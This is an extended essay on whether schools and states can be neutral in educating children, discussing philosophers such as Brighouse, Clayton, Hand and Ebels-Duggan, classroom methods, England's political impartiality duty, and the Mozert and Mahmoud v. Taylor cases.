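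Brighouse doesn't think a government must be neutral in its policies about children. We respect adults' convictions partly because they are the adults' own, and children haven't yet had the chance to make their convictions their own. This is a fair point about children, but a law on schooling also coerces their parents. If the district fines a mother for keeping her 15-year-old son at home, she can complain on her own behalf, because her convictions are her own. Brighouse answers that the child's interests should take precedence over hers. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the law is neutral.

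He also argues that his case for these lessons may be neutral. It rests on the claim that rational comparison finds a good life more reliably than other methods do. This is a claim about knowledge rather than morals, and Brighouse thinks people's identities depend less on such abstract beliefs than on their moral ones. That may be true of most people, but probably not of a community whose members regard trust in their own judgment as a form of pride. They would see the claim as a denial of their religion.

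### Whether schools manufacture consent

Brighouse has a separate worry about civic education, which teaches children the values and habits on which a liberal state depends. Such a state claims to be legitimate partly because its citizens freely accept it. Their acceptance is much weaker evidence of legitimacy if teachers trained them to accept the state before they could think about it. Brighouse compares such training to putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply.

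Brighouse thinks the worst offender is the political theorist William Galston, who would have schools teach "a nobler, moralizing history" full of heroes, even where careful research supports a more complicated story. He prefers Gutmann's civic education because it teaches pupils to think critically, but objects that it equips them to question the values they have learned without encouraging them to do so. Gutmann believes children can see the force of the reasons against bigotry only after they have come to be repelled by it. Brighouse accepts this psychological claim, but concludes that schools must later return to the values they have taught and invite pupils to criticise them.

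The worry applies to Rawls as well. Rawls thinks a theory of justice is stronger if people who grow up under just institutions come to support them. He insists that this support should be reasoned and informed, which rules out Galston's heroes. But people who learned from childhood to find the institutions reasonable will probably think their support is well reasoned, whether or not it is.

Abolishing civic education wouldn't solve the problem. Brighouse points out that a state also influences its citizens through national holidays and official histories, and that by guaranteeing their rights, it encourages them to see themselves as having rights. He would rather give pupils the means to resist this influence. They would study history as a social science, including its uncertainties, and learn about rival political ideologies, including non-liberal ones. He also suggests that legitimacy may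 come in degrees, so that citizens' consent counts for more when they face fewer obstacles to refusing it.

Schouten replies that some laws don't need majority consent. Protection for freedom of conscience would be legitimate even if most people voted against it. She argues that schools don't harm legitimacy if they dispose pupils to accept only basic protections of this kind. This seems right for those protections, but schools rarely limit themselves to them. A course that also teaches pupils to admire their country's voting system or economy influences their consent to things that do need it, and Brighouse's remedy still seems necessary for such courses.

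### Clayton on parents

Rawls and Brighouse are mainly concerned with what the state may do. The political theorist Matthew Clayton applies similar limits to parents. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), he argued that a family is like a state in that children don't choose their parents and can't easily leave them, and parents use coercion to enforce decisions that deeply affect their children's lives. He concluded that if a government may not enrol its citizens in a religion, parents may not enrol their children in one either, or in any other comprehensive doctrine, meaning a view about how to live that covers much more than politics. On his view, atheist parents may not set out to raise an atheist.

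In *Independence for Children*, Clayton (2025) develops this into a general account of upbringing. He argues that children become entitled to adopt their own views of religion and well-being as they develop. While they are young, adults should raise them according to ideals and reasons that they can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they then hold. He thinks parents owe children this so that they won't later be alienated from their upbringing. He also considers what his view implies for how parents approach work, consumption, gender and food.

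This is a demanding form of neutrality of justification. It lets the school board teach mathematics and constitutional rights, because adults of almost any faith could accept the reasons for teaching them. But it also implies that the traditional parents shouldn't raise their children as members of their religion at all, which would trouble them far more than a course in comparative religion. Clayton's claim is about what parents owe their children, though, and a person could accept it without wanting the state to inspect anyone's home.

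Probably no upbringing could meet Clayton's standard for every adult a child might become. Graeme, the father in Millum's example, refused the infant baptism that his daughter needed to join a local sect. If she grows up to believe that the sect is right, Clayton could say that she can still accept her father's reason, which was to leave religious decisions to her. But if her new faith teaches that parents have a duty to consecrate their children, she can't accept that reason without giving up part of her faith. Clayton would then have to say that her complaint is unreasonable or counts for less than that of a woman whose parents enrolled her in a religion she later rejected. He may be right, but he would need an argument that doesn't depend on ranking the two women's lives.

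### Ebels-Duggan and neutrality at a higher level

In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan starts from premises close to Rawls's but trusts parents much more. She values what she calls civic friendship, in which citizens use the state's power over one another only in ways that each can accept. She thinks this requires a law to have a justification that reasonable citizens can accept while still believing that their own convictions are true. She rejects the view, held by many followers of Rawls, that it requires citizens to set their deepest convictions aside in political argument.

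Ebels-Duggan argues that no single kind of school can meet this standard. Suppose a careers lesson includes the army among the jobs pupils might choose. The lesson treats enlisting as a matter of taste, but pacifist parents think it is wrong. If the teacher drops the army from the list because enlisting is wrong, she sides with the pacifists. People disagree about which choices are matters of taste, as well as about which choices are good. Ebels-Duggan also doubts that young children can tell a teacher who discusses several views evenly from one who thinks they are all equally good.

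So she would take neutrality to "a higher level". The state would let parents choose, within limits, which worldview their children's school teaches. The school could teach that worldview as true, but it would have to present others respectfully. In the district, the traditional community could have a school where the teacher explains Buddhism fairly, says that it is mistaken, and adds that Buddhists are fellow citizens who deserve respect. Ebels-Duggan thinks that such a teacher may set a better example than a neutral one, because pupils can watch her being fair to people she disagrees with. That is plausible, though she supports it with an argument rather than a study.

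Her proposal is probably the easiest of these for most religious parents to live with, but the state would still have to make some controversial decisions. The policy applies only to reasonable parents, and Ebels-Duggan thinks parents are not reasonable if they want to shield their children from all knowledge of other views. Someone also has to decide whether a school's account of Buddhism is respectful enough. The state would have fewer such decisions to make, though, than if it ran one common school.

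The more serious difficulty concerns the children. Ebels-Duggan argues that her schools needn't threaten their autonomy, as long as autonomy means being thoughtful about one's values and knowing that others live differently. She rightly rejects the idea that people should be able to treat every commitment as open. A woman who can't seriously imagine becoming a racist has been well educated. But Brighouse's girl needs to work out whether she can live well in the way her parents chose, and she may find this harder at a school that teaches every day that leaving that way of life would be a grave mistake. A girl with the same temperament and more easygoing parents would have better prospects. The state's neutrality between the two sets of parents has left their daughters with unequal prospects.

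### Gutmann, Tomasi and Levinson

Some political liberals hoped that schools could prepare children for citizenship without making them more autonomous in private life. Gutmann argued in the 1995 article "Civic Education and Social Diversity" that this was unlikely. Citizens have to take seriously the claims of people who live very differently, so schools must teach pupils to understand and assess unfamiliar views. But people need "most (if not all)" of the same skills to think about their own lives. A girl in the district who learns to ask a candidate for evidence about taxes can put the same kind of question to an elder of her church. A school that aims to teach only citizenship might therefore teach much the same lessons as one that aims to teach autonomy.

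It doesn't follow that she will question the elder. In the studies of curriculum reform, beliefs changed most on the subjects pupils were taught. Schouten also notes that examining other people's values may require different, though overlapping, skills from examining one's own. She doubts that citizens need to study each other's religions closely to respect each other as political equals. Gutmann's argument shows that civic education makes autonomy easier to acquire, but probably not that it routinely produces autonomous people.

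In *Liberalism Beyond Justice* (2001), the political philosopher John Tomasi considered attitudes as well as skills. He described a "spillover" of public values into private life. A woman who has learned to think of herself as an equal citizen with rights may find it harder than her grandmother did to defer to her husband, even if no teacher has ever mentioned marriage. Tomasi thought that political liberals should take some responsibility for such effects, and that civic education should help pupils work out how their public role fits with their religious or moral traditions. For the traditional children, this might mean discussing how a faithful member of their community can also be a good citizen. The idea is humane but risky, because a public school that advises children on how to be good believers will soon be teaching theology.

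Neither argument refutes neutrality of justification, because Gutmann and Tomasi both describe effects, and Rawls had already given up on neutrality of effect. But the effects matter to parents, who may object if a school changes their daughter's religion, even unintentionally.

Meira Levinson, a philosopher of education, is also willing to give up some neutrality of justification. In *The Demands of Liberal Education* (1999), she argued that liberals should admit they value autonomy and want schools to develop it. Her perfectionism is weak because the state would foster the capacity for autonomy in children without requiring adults to use it. A man could leave school able to think for himself and then join a monastery where others made most of his decisions. Schouten notes that Levinson, like Ackerman, thinks children need some cultural coherence first.

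Levinson and Brighouse might teach many of the same lessons but would justify them differently to a traditional mother. Levinson would tell her that the capacity for autonomy is good for her son. Brighouse would tell her that some children do not suit the life they are born into, that nobody can tell in advance which ones, and that her son needs to be able to find another life if he is one of them. The mother is more likely to accept Brighouse's reason, since 15 in every 100 children already leave her community.

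For this reason, Brighouse's defence withstands the objections best. It doesn't depend on schools having equal effects, so it is compatible with spillover. Unlike Clayton's, it doesn't require adults to guess what a child will later believe, and unlike Ebels-Duggan's, it doesn't leave her prospects mainly to her parents. It would support the board's rule, with the apprenticeships and the secular views added. A board that took the defence seriously would also examine what the secular children learn, because, as Schouten points out, friends, the media and popular culture can train a child to be a consumer in much the same way as some religious upbringings train a child in a faith.

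The defence reaches its limit if the mother replies that obedience is a surer guide to a good life than comparing alternatives, because Brighouse then has to say that she is wrong. He can call this a claim about knowledge, but she will hear a judgment about how to live, and Levinson's weak perfectionism seems the more candid description. The board can fairly tell her that the rule wasn't designed to weaken her religion and that it treats other outlooks the same way, but the rule still favours the board's view of reason over her view of obedience.

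## Teaching methods designed to be neutral

Teachers have to respond when a pupil asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, but the school board's rule is a principle about the board's reasons and doesn't settle what they should say. Educators have designed several methods for handling such questions without taking sides. Each method requires someone to decide first which questions are open and which answers deserve a hearing.

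### Mill's examinations

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill proposed that the state should require every child to be educated but leave most of the teaching to schools that parents chose. He feared that a general state education would make people all alike. The state would hold annual public examinations, starting with reading, and could fine a father whose child failed without a good excuse. Examinations beyond a compulsory minimum would be voluntary and lead to certificates.

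Examiners would test only facts and established science. On religion, politics and other disputed subjects, they could ask who holds an opinion and on what grounds, but not whether it is true. A butcher's son could get full marks for explaining why some philosophers think it wrong to eat meat. Mill saw no objection to examining an atheist on the evidence for Christianity, provided he didn't have to profess belief in it. The French philosopher Condorcet made a similar distinction in 1791. *A Contractualist Approach to Politicized Education* (Pike, 2023) quotes a passage in which he accepts that schools should teach the country's constitution as a fact, but not as a doctrine that pupils must adore.

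Mill's rule would keep candidates from having to lie about their beliefs, but it binds only examiners, so a Baptist school could still teach Baptist doctrine as true all year if its pupils could also explain what Catholics think. Ebels-Duggan's proposal similarly makes the state neutral among schools without making each school neutral.

The examiner still has to decide which claims are facts and which are disputed. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared in the same year as *On Liberty*. An examiner in the 1860s who treated evolution as established science would have marked a creationist answer wrong, while one who treated it as disputed would have asked only who believed it and why. Arold's research on American science standards suggests that such decisions can affect what pupils believe as adults.

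The examiner must also choose among the facts. Pike notes that schools can't teach every fact, so even a teacher who sticks to "just the facts" may influence pupils by choosing which ones matter. More research wouldn't remove the need to choose. As Hand argues in *What students learn is more important than how*, evidence can show which teaching methods work, but which knowledge is worth having is a question about values.

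Nobody seems to have tried Mill's whole scheme, so its effects are unknown. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* examines a reading by the philosopher Charles Larmore on which the scheme's justification isn't neutral. Larmore thinks Mill's principles are neutral among ways of life but rest on the value of individuality, which many people reject.

### Values clarification

In 1966 the American educators Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon published *Values and Teaching*, which launched values clarification, the method Gutmann criticised. A teacher who uses it helps pupils work out what they value without telling them what to value. If a girl says that eating meat is wrong, the teacher might ask which other views she considered, whether she has told her friends, and whether she eats meat herself.

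The questions follow seven criteria, which a post on Oxford University Press's blog groups under choosing, prizing and acting. According to Raths and his colleagues, people hold a value only if they have chosen it freely, from alternatives, after thinking about the consequences. They must also be glad of the choice and willing to affirm it publicly, and they must act on it and do so repeatedly.

A boy who bullies smaller children could meet all seven criteria. He has thought about leaving them alone, is proud of frightening them, boasts about it, and does it every week. A girl who prays daily because she believes God commands it might not meet them, since she has never regarded prayer as one option among several. A teacher who applied the criteria strictly would have to count bullying as a value but not the girl's prayer. The method's main value judgment is therefore its definition of a value,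 which favours people who choose for themselves.

Wagner (1981) argues in *Simon, Indoctrination and Ethical Relativism* that values clarification fails as moral education if it contains no moral doctrine. He thinks there is good reason to believe it does contain one, in which case its supporters can't claim to have avoided indoctrination. Gutmann objected to the doctrine itself, which treats a racist pupil's opinion as no worse than anyone else's. The school's ordinary rules will deal with bullies and racists, as a defender could reply, but then the school is relying on moral teaching that its official method can't supply.

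Alan Lockwood reviewed evaluations of values clarification in 1978 and found little sound evidence that it changed pupils' values or raised their self-esteem. Part of the difficulty was deciding what would count as success. Dixon (1978), in *An Investigation into the Use of Raths' Values Clarification Strategies*, studied grade eight pupils with instruments that Raths had designed to measure "valuing". A higher score would mean that pupils had learned to do what Raths recommended, but to judge whether their values had improved, a researcher would have to decide which values are better.

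### The neutral chairman

Lawrence Stenhouse began the Humanities Curriculum Project in Britain in 1967, when the government was planning to raise the school leaving age to 16. The project was for pupils aged about 14 to 16 and gave them packs of documents on subjects such as war, poverty, the family and relations between the sexes. Pupils discussed a poem, a photograph or a newspaper report, and the teacher acted as a neutral chairman. The chairman asked for reasons, protected unpopular opinions and brought in another document if the group was ignoring part of the subject, but never gave a personal view of the issue.

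Stenhouse asked teachers to be neutral about the issue under discussion because their authority over pupils gives their opinions more weight than the merits justify. He didn't claim that the project was free of values. It favoured reason over unreason and respect for other people over contempt, and he didn't ask teachers to be neutral about how pupils discussed the issue.

Even so, the project's staff chose the issues and the documents. A lesson on eating meat would probably go differently if it began with a photograph of a slaughterhouse than if it began with one of a family farm. The chairman also had to notice when the group had missed something important, which required a view of what was important.

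Race relations tested the method hardest, because many people thought teachers shouldn't be neutral about racism. The Schools Council, which had helped to fund the project, refused to publish the project's pack on race. In a later experiment, Stenhouse and his colleagues had some teachers act as neutral chairmen in lessons on race and others openly oppose racism. On average, pupils in both groups became slightly more tolerant than pupils who had no such lessons, though some became less tolerant. The chairmen's silence about racism doesn't seem to have encouraged it, though openly opposing it did no obvious harm either.

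The philosopher Mary Warnock objected to the neutral chairman in her 1975 essay "The Neutral Teacher". Pupils have to learn what counts as evidence and how to draw conclusions from it. Warnock thought that a teacher who never says which conclusion the evidence supports has failed to teach the latter. After a year with such a teacher, a class may infer that educated people don't reach conclusions about serious matters, or that one conclusion is as good as another.

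Warnock's objection that pupils learn indecision from a silent teacher is a good one against a school where every teacher acts as a neutral chairman all day. It is weaker against a project that took up a few hours a week, since the same pupils could watch their science teacher, and each other, draw conclusions. Warnock's essay was a philosophical argument, and it would take a study to show whether pupils really learn indecision this way.

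### Teachers who say what they think

From 2005 to 2009, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied 35 teachers, some of whom disclosed their political views and some of whom withheld them, and 1,001 students. *Freedom of teach*, a student newspaper article, reports that the study took place in 21 high schools in the American Midwest. In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy reports that 79 percent of the 518 students who answered one question thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions. Students were much less happy about teachers who pushed their opinions. About half the teachers worried that even sharing a view would influence the class.

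Hess and McAvoy found excellent teachers among both those who share their views with students and those who don't, so they don't recommend a single rule. In an NPR interview, Michigan Public's *Politics In The Classroom* (2015), Hess says they also found no evidence of teachers deliberately trying to indoctrinate students. According to *Freedom of teach*, most students didn't change their beliefs after hearing their teacher's views. That is reassuring, but teachers weren't randomly assigned to share or withhold their views, and students may not always know what has influenced them.

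McAvoy gives the example of a teacher, Mr. Ford, whose class has spent two weeks on the right to own guns. The students are evenly split over a ban on assault rifles, and one asks Mr. Ford what he thinks. He declines to answer and asks someone from each side to make the best case for the other side. McAvoy thinks he could equally well have said that he was inclined to oppose a ban but was troubled by how many Americans supported one. That answer would also have met Warnock's objection, because the students would have seen an adult reach a conclusion and still take the opposing evidence seriously.

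A teacher who has decided not to share political views may disclose them anyway, which McAvoy and Hess call "political seepage". In another of McAvoy's examples, Ms. Wishner remarks during an economics lecture that all the indicators improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they're talking about. Some students will infer that she is a Democrat, while others will write the remark down as fact. Hess and McAvoy often found students in the same class disagreeing about whether their teacher disclosed political views. McAvoy also cites research by Nancy and Richard Niemi, who found that teachers typically didn't remember making such remarks and believed they kept their politics out of class. A rule against disclosure would do little to prevent such remarks, since Ms. Wishner would believe she was following it.

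To follow such a rule, a teacher must first know what counts as a political view. McAvoy limits the term to matters that are open for debate in society, so a teacher who corrects a student's denial of the Holocaust is not disclosing a political view. The teachers in the study urged students to register and vote, which they regarded as part of their job. But Americans are free not to vote, and someone who abstains on religious grounds might reasonably call this advocacy.

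### Hand's test for settled questions

Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, has proposed a general test for deciding which questions are open. He distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from nondirective teaching, which aims only to help them understand the arguments. Under his "epistemic criterion", a teacher should be nondirective when reasonable people could hold opposing views on the question, and directive when the evidence and arguments settle it.

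*Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a guide to one of Hand's papers, sets out the two tests that Hand rejects for whether a question is open. A behavioural test would treat a question as open whenever people disagree about it, which would require teachers to be neutral about whether the earth is flat. A political test would leave open any moral question that the state's public values, such as basic rights, don't settle. Hand objects that the political test confuses persuasion with coercion. The state shouldn't force adults to eat vegetables, but a teacher may try to convince children that vegetables are good for them.

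Hand sorts moral standards into three groups in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*. Justified standards, such as keeping promises and not cheating, have decisively good reasons, and teachers should help pupils see them. Teachers should present both sides of controversial standards, such as not eating meat, and expose the flaws in the arguments for unjustified standards. Hand considers the rule against homosexual acts unjustified. He examines three arguments that such acts are wrong, finds none rationally defensible, and concludes that schools should teach that homosexual acts are morally acceptable.

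He also counts voting in elections among the controversial standards. If he is right, the teachers who urged their students to vote should also have presented the case for not voting.

Critics of Hand often call directive moral teaching indoctrination. Hand defines indoctrination as getting people to believe something by means other than relevant evidence and argument. A teacher who uses good reasons to persuade a class that cheating is wrong is doing the opposite. He thinks presenting a settled question as an open one is closer to deception. Pupils can still investigate the question for themselves, much as they do chemistry experiments whose results their teacher already knows.

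The test gives the right answer about the flat earth, and it stops a noisy minority from turning every fact into a controversy, but it depends on the judgment of the teachers who apply it. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* agrees with Hand that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrination, but warns that they may mistake controversial standards for settled ones. Hand (2020) rejects the complaint that sorting settled standards from controversial ones demands too much of teachers. He could add that teachers also make the opposite mistake, as when a cautious teacher presents racism as a matter of opinion. Still, a teacher who is sure of a view tends to think that reason requires it, so the test offers the least protection against the most confident teachers.

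Religious parents may object to the standard itself. Aldridge suggests that students look to the Catholic philosopher John Finnis for a defensible argument on the other side. Ruth's Baptist parents might not offer a philosophical argument, because they think scripture settles the question. Hand's test doesn't count their confidence in scripture as a reason unless they can defend it to people who don't share their faith. That may well be the right policy for a public school, but it gives reason priority over revelation, as Brighouse's defence of comparing ways of life does.

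Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, raises a more practical difficulty. Hand distinguishes the two kinds of teaching by the teacher's intention, so two teachers could give identical lessons and only one of them be at fault. Tillson suggests looking at what teachers do, such as which answers they mark wrong. He also thinks Hand's main arguments for the test fail, and he would apply it only where false beliefs do serious harm. This would narrow the test considerably, but it adds another value judgment, because people disagree about harm too. For example, a parent who believes in hell will think religious error does the most harm.

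Hand himself considered an exception in a seminar advertised by the Education University of Hong Kong as *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025). Hess and McAvoy argue that teachers should treat a political question as open while it is being contested in elections, courts and legislatures, even if the arguments clearly favour one side. This respects pupils as future voters, but it also allows a party to reopen a settled question by campaigning on it. They do set a limit in the case of climate change. In the NPR interview, Hess says that teachers should treat its existence as settled and the question of what to do about it as open.

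### England's duty of political impartiality

Under sections 406 and 407 of the *Education Act 1996*, state schools in England must forbid the promotion of partisan political views and take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. Similar duties apply to independent schools. In February 2022 the Department for Education published guidance on these duties. According to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Political Impartiality in Schools* (2022), recent controversies had left some teachers less confident about applying the duties.

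The current version of the guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*, dates from March 2025. Teachers have to be "fair and dispassionate", a phrase from a 2007 court case in which a parent challenged the distribution of Al Gore's climate film to schools. They don't have to give each side equal time or present an opposing view for every opinion. This standard is close to neutrality of treatment. The department doesn't ban teachers from sharing their opinions, but it advises against it unless they are confident they won't be promoting those opinions.

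The duty of balance covers only political issues, and much of the guidance is about recognising them. Schools can teach the science of climate change as fact, but a lesson on possible solutions may need balance. They should say plainly that racism is unacceptable, but they may not promote a campaign to take money away from the police. When a class studies the decriminalisation of homosexuality in 1967, the teacher may explain what opponents believed but needn't present those beliefs as acceptable today.

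The department regards some moral views, such as opposition to racism, as "shared principles" rather than political issues. It treats an ethical question as political if the public is still debating it and people hold "different legitimate views", even when the main parties agree. A teacher can't tell whether a view is legitimate by counting the people who hold it, since many people hold prejudiced views. The department and Hand reach similar conclusions about homosexuality, but Hand appeals to reason and the department appeals to principles that it says underpin society. Fifty years earlier, the same appeal to shared principles might have produced a very different lesson on homosexuality.

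The law requires schools to be balanced, but it also requires them to actively promote democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty and mutual respect, and they don't have to balance these values against opposing ones. For example, a school may teach about a group that wants to abolish democracy, but it must not use the group's materials, even harmless ones. Faith schools have more freedom in one respect, because the department doesn't apply the impartiality duty to teaching that follows the tenets of a school's religion. A Catholic school and a secular school can therefore have different duties when they teach the same moral question.

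The department advises schools to avoid promoting any view on a topic if they are unsure whether it is political. This is prudent for a head teacher, but on Hand's view it risks misleading pupils when the question is settled. Some critics expected schools to avoid difficult topics altogether. In *Political impartiality guidance*, Whittaker reported warnings in 2022 that the department's guidance could discourage teaching on some issues, and a critic quoted in FE News predicted the same. Neither article gives evidence that this had happened.

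The department also tells schools to take parents' complaints about bias seriously. An American survey of 537 adults in March 2025 suggests that such complaints may themselves be biased (Torres, 2026, *Americans’ Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*). In the survey, 57 percent said that public schools should promote no particular political views, 16 percent wanted schools to promote conservative views, and 9 percent wanted them to promote liberal ones. Each person then read about a teacher who had told his class how he voted in 2024. Among Democrats and Republicans, 35 percent disapproved when the teacher had backed their own party's candidate, and 55 percent when he had backed the other party's.

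The gap disappeared when Torres grouped people by their opinion of Donald Trump instead of by party, so its size is uncertain. Telling a class how one voted also differs from teaching unfairly. But if parents generally judge teachers this way, a school where most families vote alike will get few complaints about lessons that favor their views, and its staff may take the lack of complaints as evidence that they are impartial.

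## Whether exposure to many views is neutral: Mozert to Mahmoud

Even a carefully balanced lesson shows children views that some parents want to keep from them. School boards often tell these parents that showing a child several ways of life takes no side, because nobody asks her to accept any of them. American judges have considered this reply in a series of cases about the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion. They ask whether the school burdens that exercise, which is a narrower question than whether the school is neutral. A school can therefore win in court without being neutral. For example, teaching children to share takes a side against selfishness, but it doesn't usually burden anyone's religion.

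In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for Amish parents who did not want to send their teenagers to high school, even though the school would not have made the teenagers renounce their faith. In reasoning that the Court quoted at length in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it said that high school would take the teenagers away from their community in their formative years and put them under "pressure to conform" to their classmates' ways. High school therefore carried "a very real threat of undermining" Amish religious life. Judges since *Yoder* have disagreed about whether the Court decided the case because of the ideas the teenagers would meet at school or because the law forced their parents to send them there.

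### The Hawkins County readers

In 1983 the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series for grades one to eight. It wanted pupils to learn "critical reading", which meant evaluating and comparing the ideas in a story as well as recognising the words. Both sides in the later lawsuit, *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education*, accepted that children needed this skill. According to Chief Judge Lively (1987), the board also accepted that any reading book teaches a child more than how to read.

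Vicki Frost, who called herself a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy, "A Visit to Mars", in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. She spent more than 200 hours going through the series and sorted her objections into 17 categories, including evolution, pacifism, magic and false views of death. She objected to a poem that encouraged children to imagine becoming part of whatever they looked at, because she considered using the imagination beyond the limits of scripture an occult practice. Another parent, Bob Mozert, objected to biographical material about women known for their achievements outside the home.

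The middle school's principal first let the children of objecting parents read an older series in the library or an office. In November 1983 the board voted unanimously to end such arrangements, and schools briefly suspended several children who refused to read the Holt books. Seven families sued.

Frost objected mainly to the series as a whole. The families counted 47 stories that referred to religions or grew out of them. Only three were Christian, and none were Protestant. Frost could accept some teaching about other faiths, but if a lesson went into detail, she wanted the teacher to tell her children that the other faith was mistaken. Otherwise, she thought, they would learn that all religions are "merely different roads to God".

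Children can learn this from a school reader that never states it. Suppose a nine-year-old reads a Buddhist story on Monday and a Christian one on Tuesday, and answers the same sort of questions about each. If no adult at school ever says which religion is right, she may conclude that nobody knows or that it doesn't matter. The county superintendent replied in an affidavit that "exposure to something does not constitute teaching" it.

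### Why the judges ruled for the schools

The trial judge, Thomas Hull, sided with the parents in 1986. He awarded them more than $50,000 and ordered the schools to let their children sit out the reading lessons and learn reading at home. In a television interview quoted in *Judge Hull and “Scopes II”* (Klein, 2021), he said that if he had made a mistake, it was "on behalf of individual freedom". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed his decision in August 1987, though its three judges gave different reasons.

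Lively decided the case on the difference between exposure and compulsion. In 1943 the Supreme Court had ruled that schools couldn't force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, which their religion forbade. But no teacher in Hawkins County had made a child declare a belief or perform a forbidden act, and a pupil who disliked a story was free to give the Bible's view of it. Lively also distinguished civil from religious toleration. Schools may teach children to "live and let live" with people of other faiths, but they may not teach that those faiths are equally true. He thought *Yoder* didn't help Frost because the Amish wanted to stay apart from modern society, whereas she wanted her children to have the skills to live in it.

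Lively doubted that making the readers more balanced would solve the problem, because balance, he wrote, "lies in the eye of the beholder". One of the parents' experts suggested adding more about Christianity and Judaism, but then smaller religions could complain of neglect.

Lively's test is a reasonable way to tell whether a school has forced a child to betray her faith, but it doesn't show that the reading textbooks were neutral. He endorsed the view that public schools should teach values such as tolerance, and he didn't claim that the textbooks were free of values. He also noted that Tennessee law required public schools to provide "character education". The superintendent's claim that the schools taught "reading, not values" was therefore hard to believe.

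Judge Cornelia Kennedy agreed with Lively but added that the schools would win even if the readers did burden the families' religion. She thought future citizens had to practise discussing difficult moral questions. She also worried about disruption, since a subject from the readers might come up again in science, and about divisions if some children left a core lesson every day because of their religion.

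Judge Danny Boggs rejected the distinction between exposure and conduct. Until the 1960s, he noted, the Catholic Church kept an index of forbidden books, and reading one was a mortal sin. A Catholic child assigned such a book would have had to do something her religion prohibited, and Boggs saw no important difference between her position and the Frost children's. He was also unconvinced by the argument about critical reading. The children who had used other books were getting good grades, and the board's own expert said it would be hard to know whether they were making adequate progress.

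Boggs still voted for the board, reluctantly, because the Supreme Court had almost never let religious objections limit a curriculum. He wrote that, as a consequence, Jewish pupils would have no free-exercise claim against books that gave an overwhelmingly negative picture of Jews, as long as the books didn't present anything as religious truth. This is a strong reason to doubt that a lesson is harmless just because it compels no one to agree. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

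### Stolzenberg and Macedo on what exposure does

In her 1993 article "He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out", the legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg argued that the parents had identified a real effect of the readers. In her view, when a school presents beliefs side by side as facts about what various people think, it trains children to view all of them with detachment, including their own.

For example, a boy may start the year saying that Jesus rose from the dead and end it saying that Christians believe Jesus rose from the dead. He hasn't stopped believing it, but he has begun to describe his faith as an outsider would. Many liberals would call this progress. A community that wants its children to receive its faith as simply true may call it a loss, and over several generations the community could disappear without anyone attacking its beliefs. Stolzenberg thought this left liberals with a dilemma,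 because they want to tolerate such communities but teach tolerance in a way that tends to dissolve them.

Nobody measured whether the Holt readers had this effect. The research on curriculum reforms makes it plausible that years of lessons would change some children's outlook, but it didn't test whether pupils had become relativists. Stolzenberg's argument therefore explains well how exposure could favor one side, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

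The political theorist Stephen Macedo replied in 1995, in an article subtitled "The Case of God v. John Rawls?", that a liberal state may accept such effects. Such a state depends on citizens who can tolerate people of other faiths and reason with them about politics, and people don't learn to do this automatically. Schools may therefore teach these habits even if this makes some religions harder to pass on. Macedo denied that parents are entitled to neutrality of effect. He wanted schools to justify their lessons by the needs of citizenship and take no position on whether any religion is true. He thought a school board might sometimes have practical reasons to excuse pupils, but that parents had no general right to insist on it.

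Macedo's reply is a good answer to a parent who says that a lesson is unfair merely because it affects her religion more than her neighbour's. But it doesn't show that every child needed these particular books. Frost's children could have learned to respect Buddhists without reading the passage about telepathy on Mars. The board's refusal to compromise also did little for the children's civic education. According to Lively, most of the children in the case left the board's schools for home schooling, religious schools or schools in other counties.

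### The Montgomery County storybooks

In the 2022–23 school year, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay or transgender characters into English lessons for children aged about 5 to 11. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl is unhappy that her favourite uncle is getting married, but she comes to like his boyfriend and enjoys the wedding. In *Prince & Knight*, a whole kingdom cheers when a prince marries the knight who helped him fight a dragon. *Born Ready* is about a child whom everyone treats as a girl until he tells his mother that he is a boy.

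The board added the books because its English curriculum had no LGBTQ characters. The people choosing them had to consider, among other things, whether a book "reinforced or disrupted" heteronormativity, the assumption that being heterosexual is the norm. At first, schools told parents when teachers would use the books, and they let children leave the room during those lessons. The board ended this in March 2023, saying that the growing number of opt-out requests was disrupting classes and that children leaving the room could stigmatise other pupils. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued.

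On June 27, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the parents. It held that they were likely to win, but it didn't finally decide the case or remove the books. Until the case ended, the board had to warn them before using these books "or any other similar book" and let their children leave.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called the books "unmistakably normative", saying that they celebrated some values and rejected opposing ones. He thought a five-year-old who saw an entire kingdom cheering a wedding would conclude that the marriage was good, though a high school student might know that popular things can be wrong. In *Born Ready*, the mother corrects a brother who says that people have to be born boys. The board's guidance suggested that teachers call similar remarks from pupils hurtful. Alito concluded that the books and the guidance together put children under the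 same sort of pressure to conform that the Court had found in *Yoder*.

Alito also wrote that judges should ask whether a lesson would substantially interfere with a child's religious development, and that whether the school could describe it as exposure was "not the touchstone". Interference would depend on the family's beliefs, the child's age, the material and whether the school presented it neutrally. He didn't discuss *Mozert*, but he rejected the view Lively had relied on, that *Yoder* was a special case about the Amish. He found the board's reasons for refusing opt-outs too weak, partly because it already let parents withdraw their children from a separate unit on sexuality.

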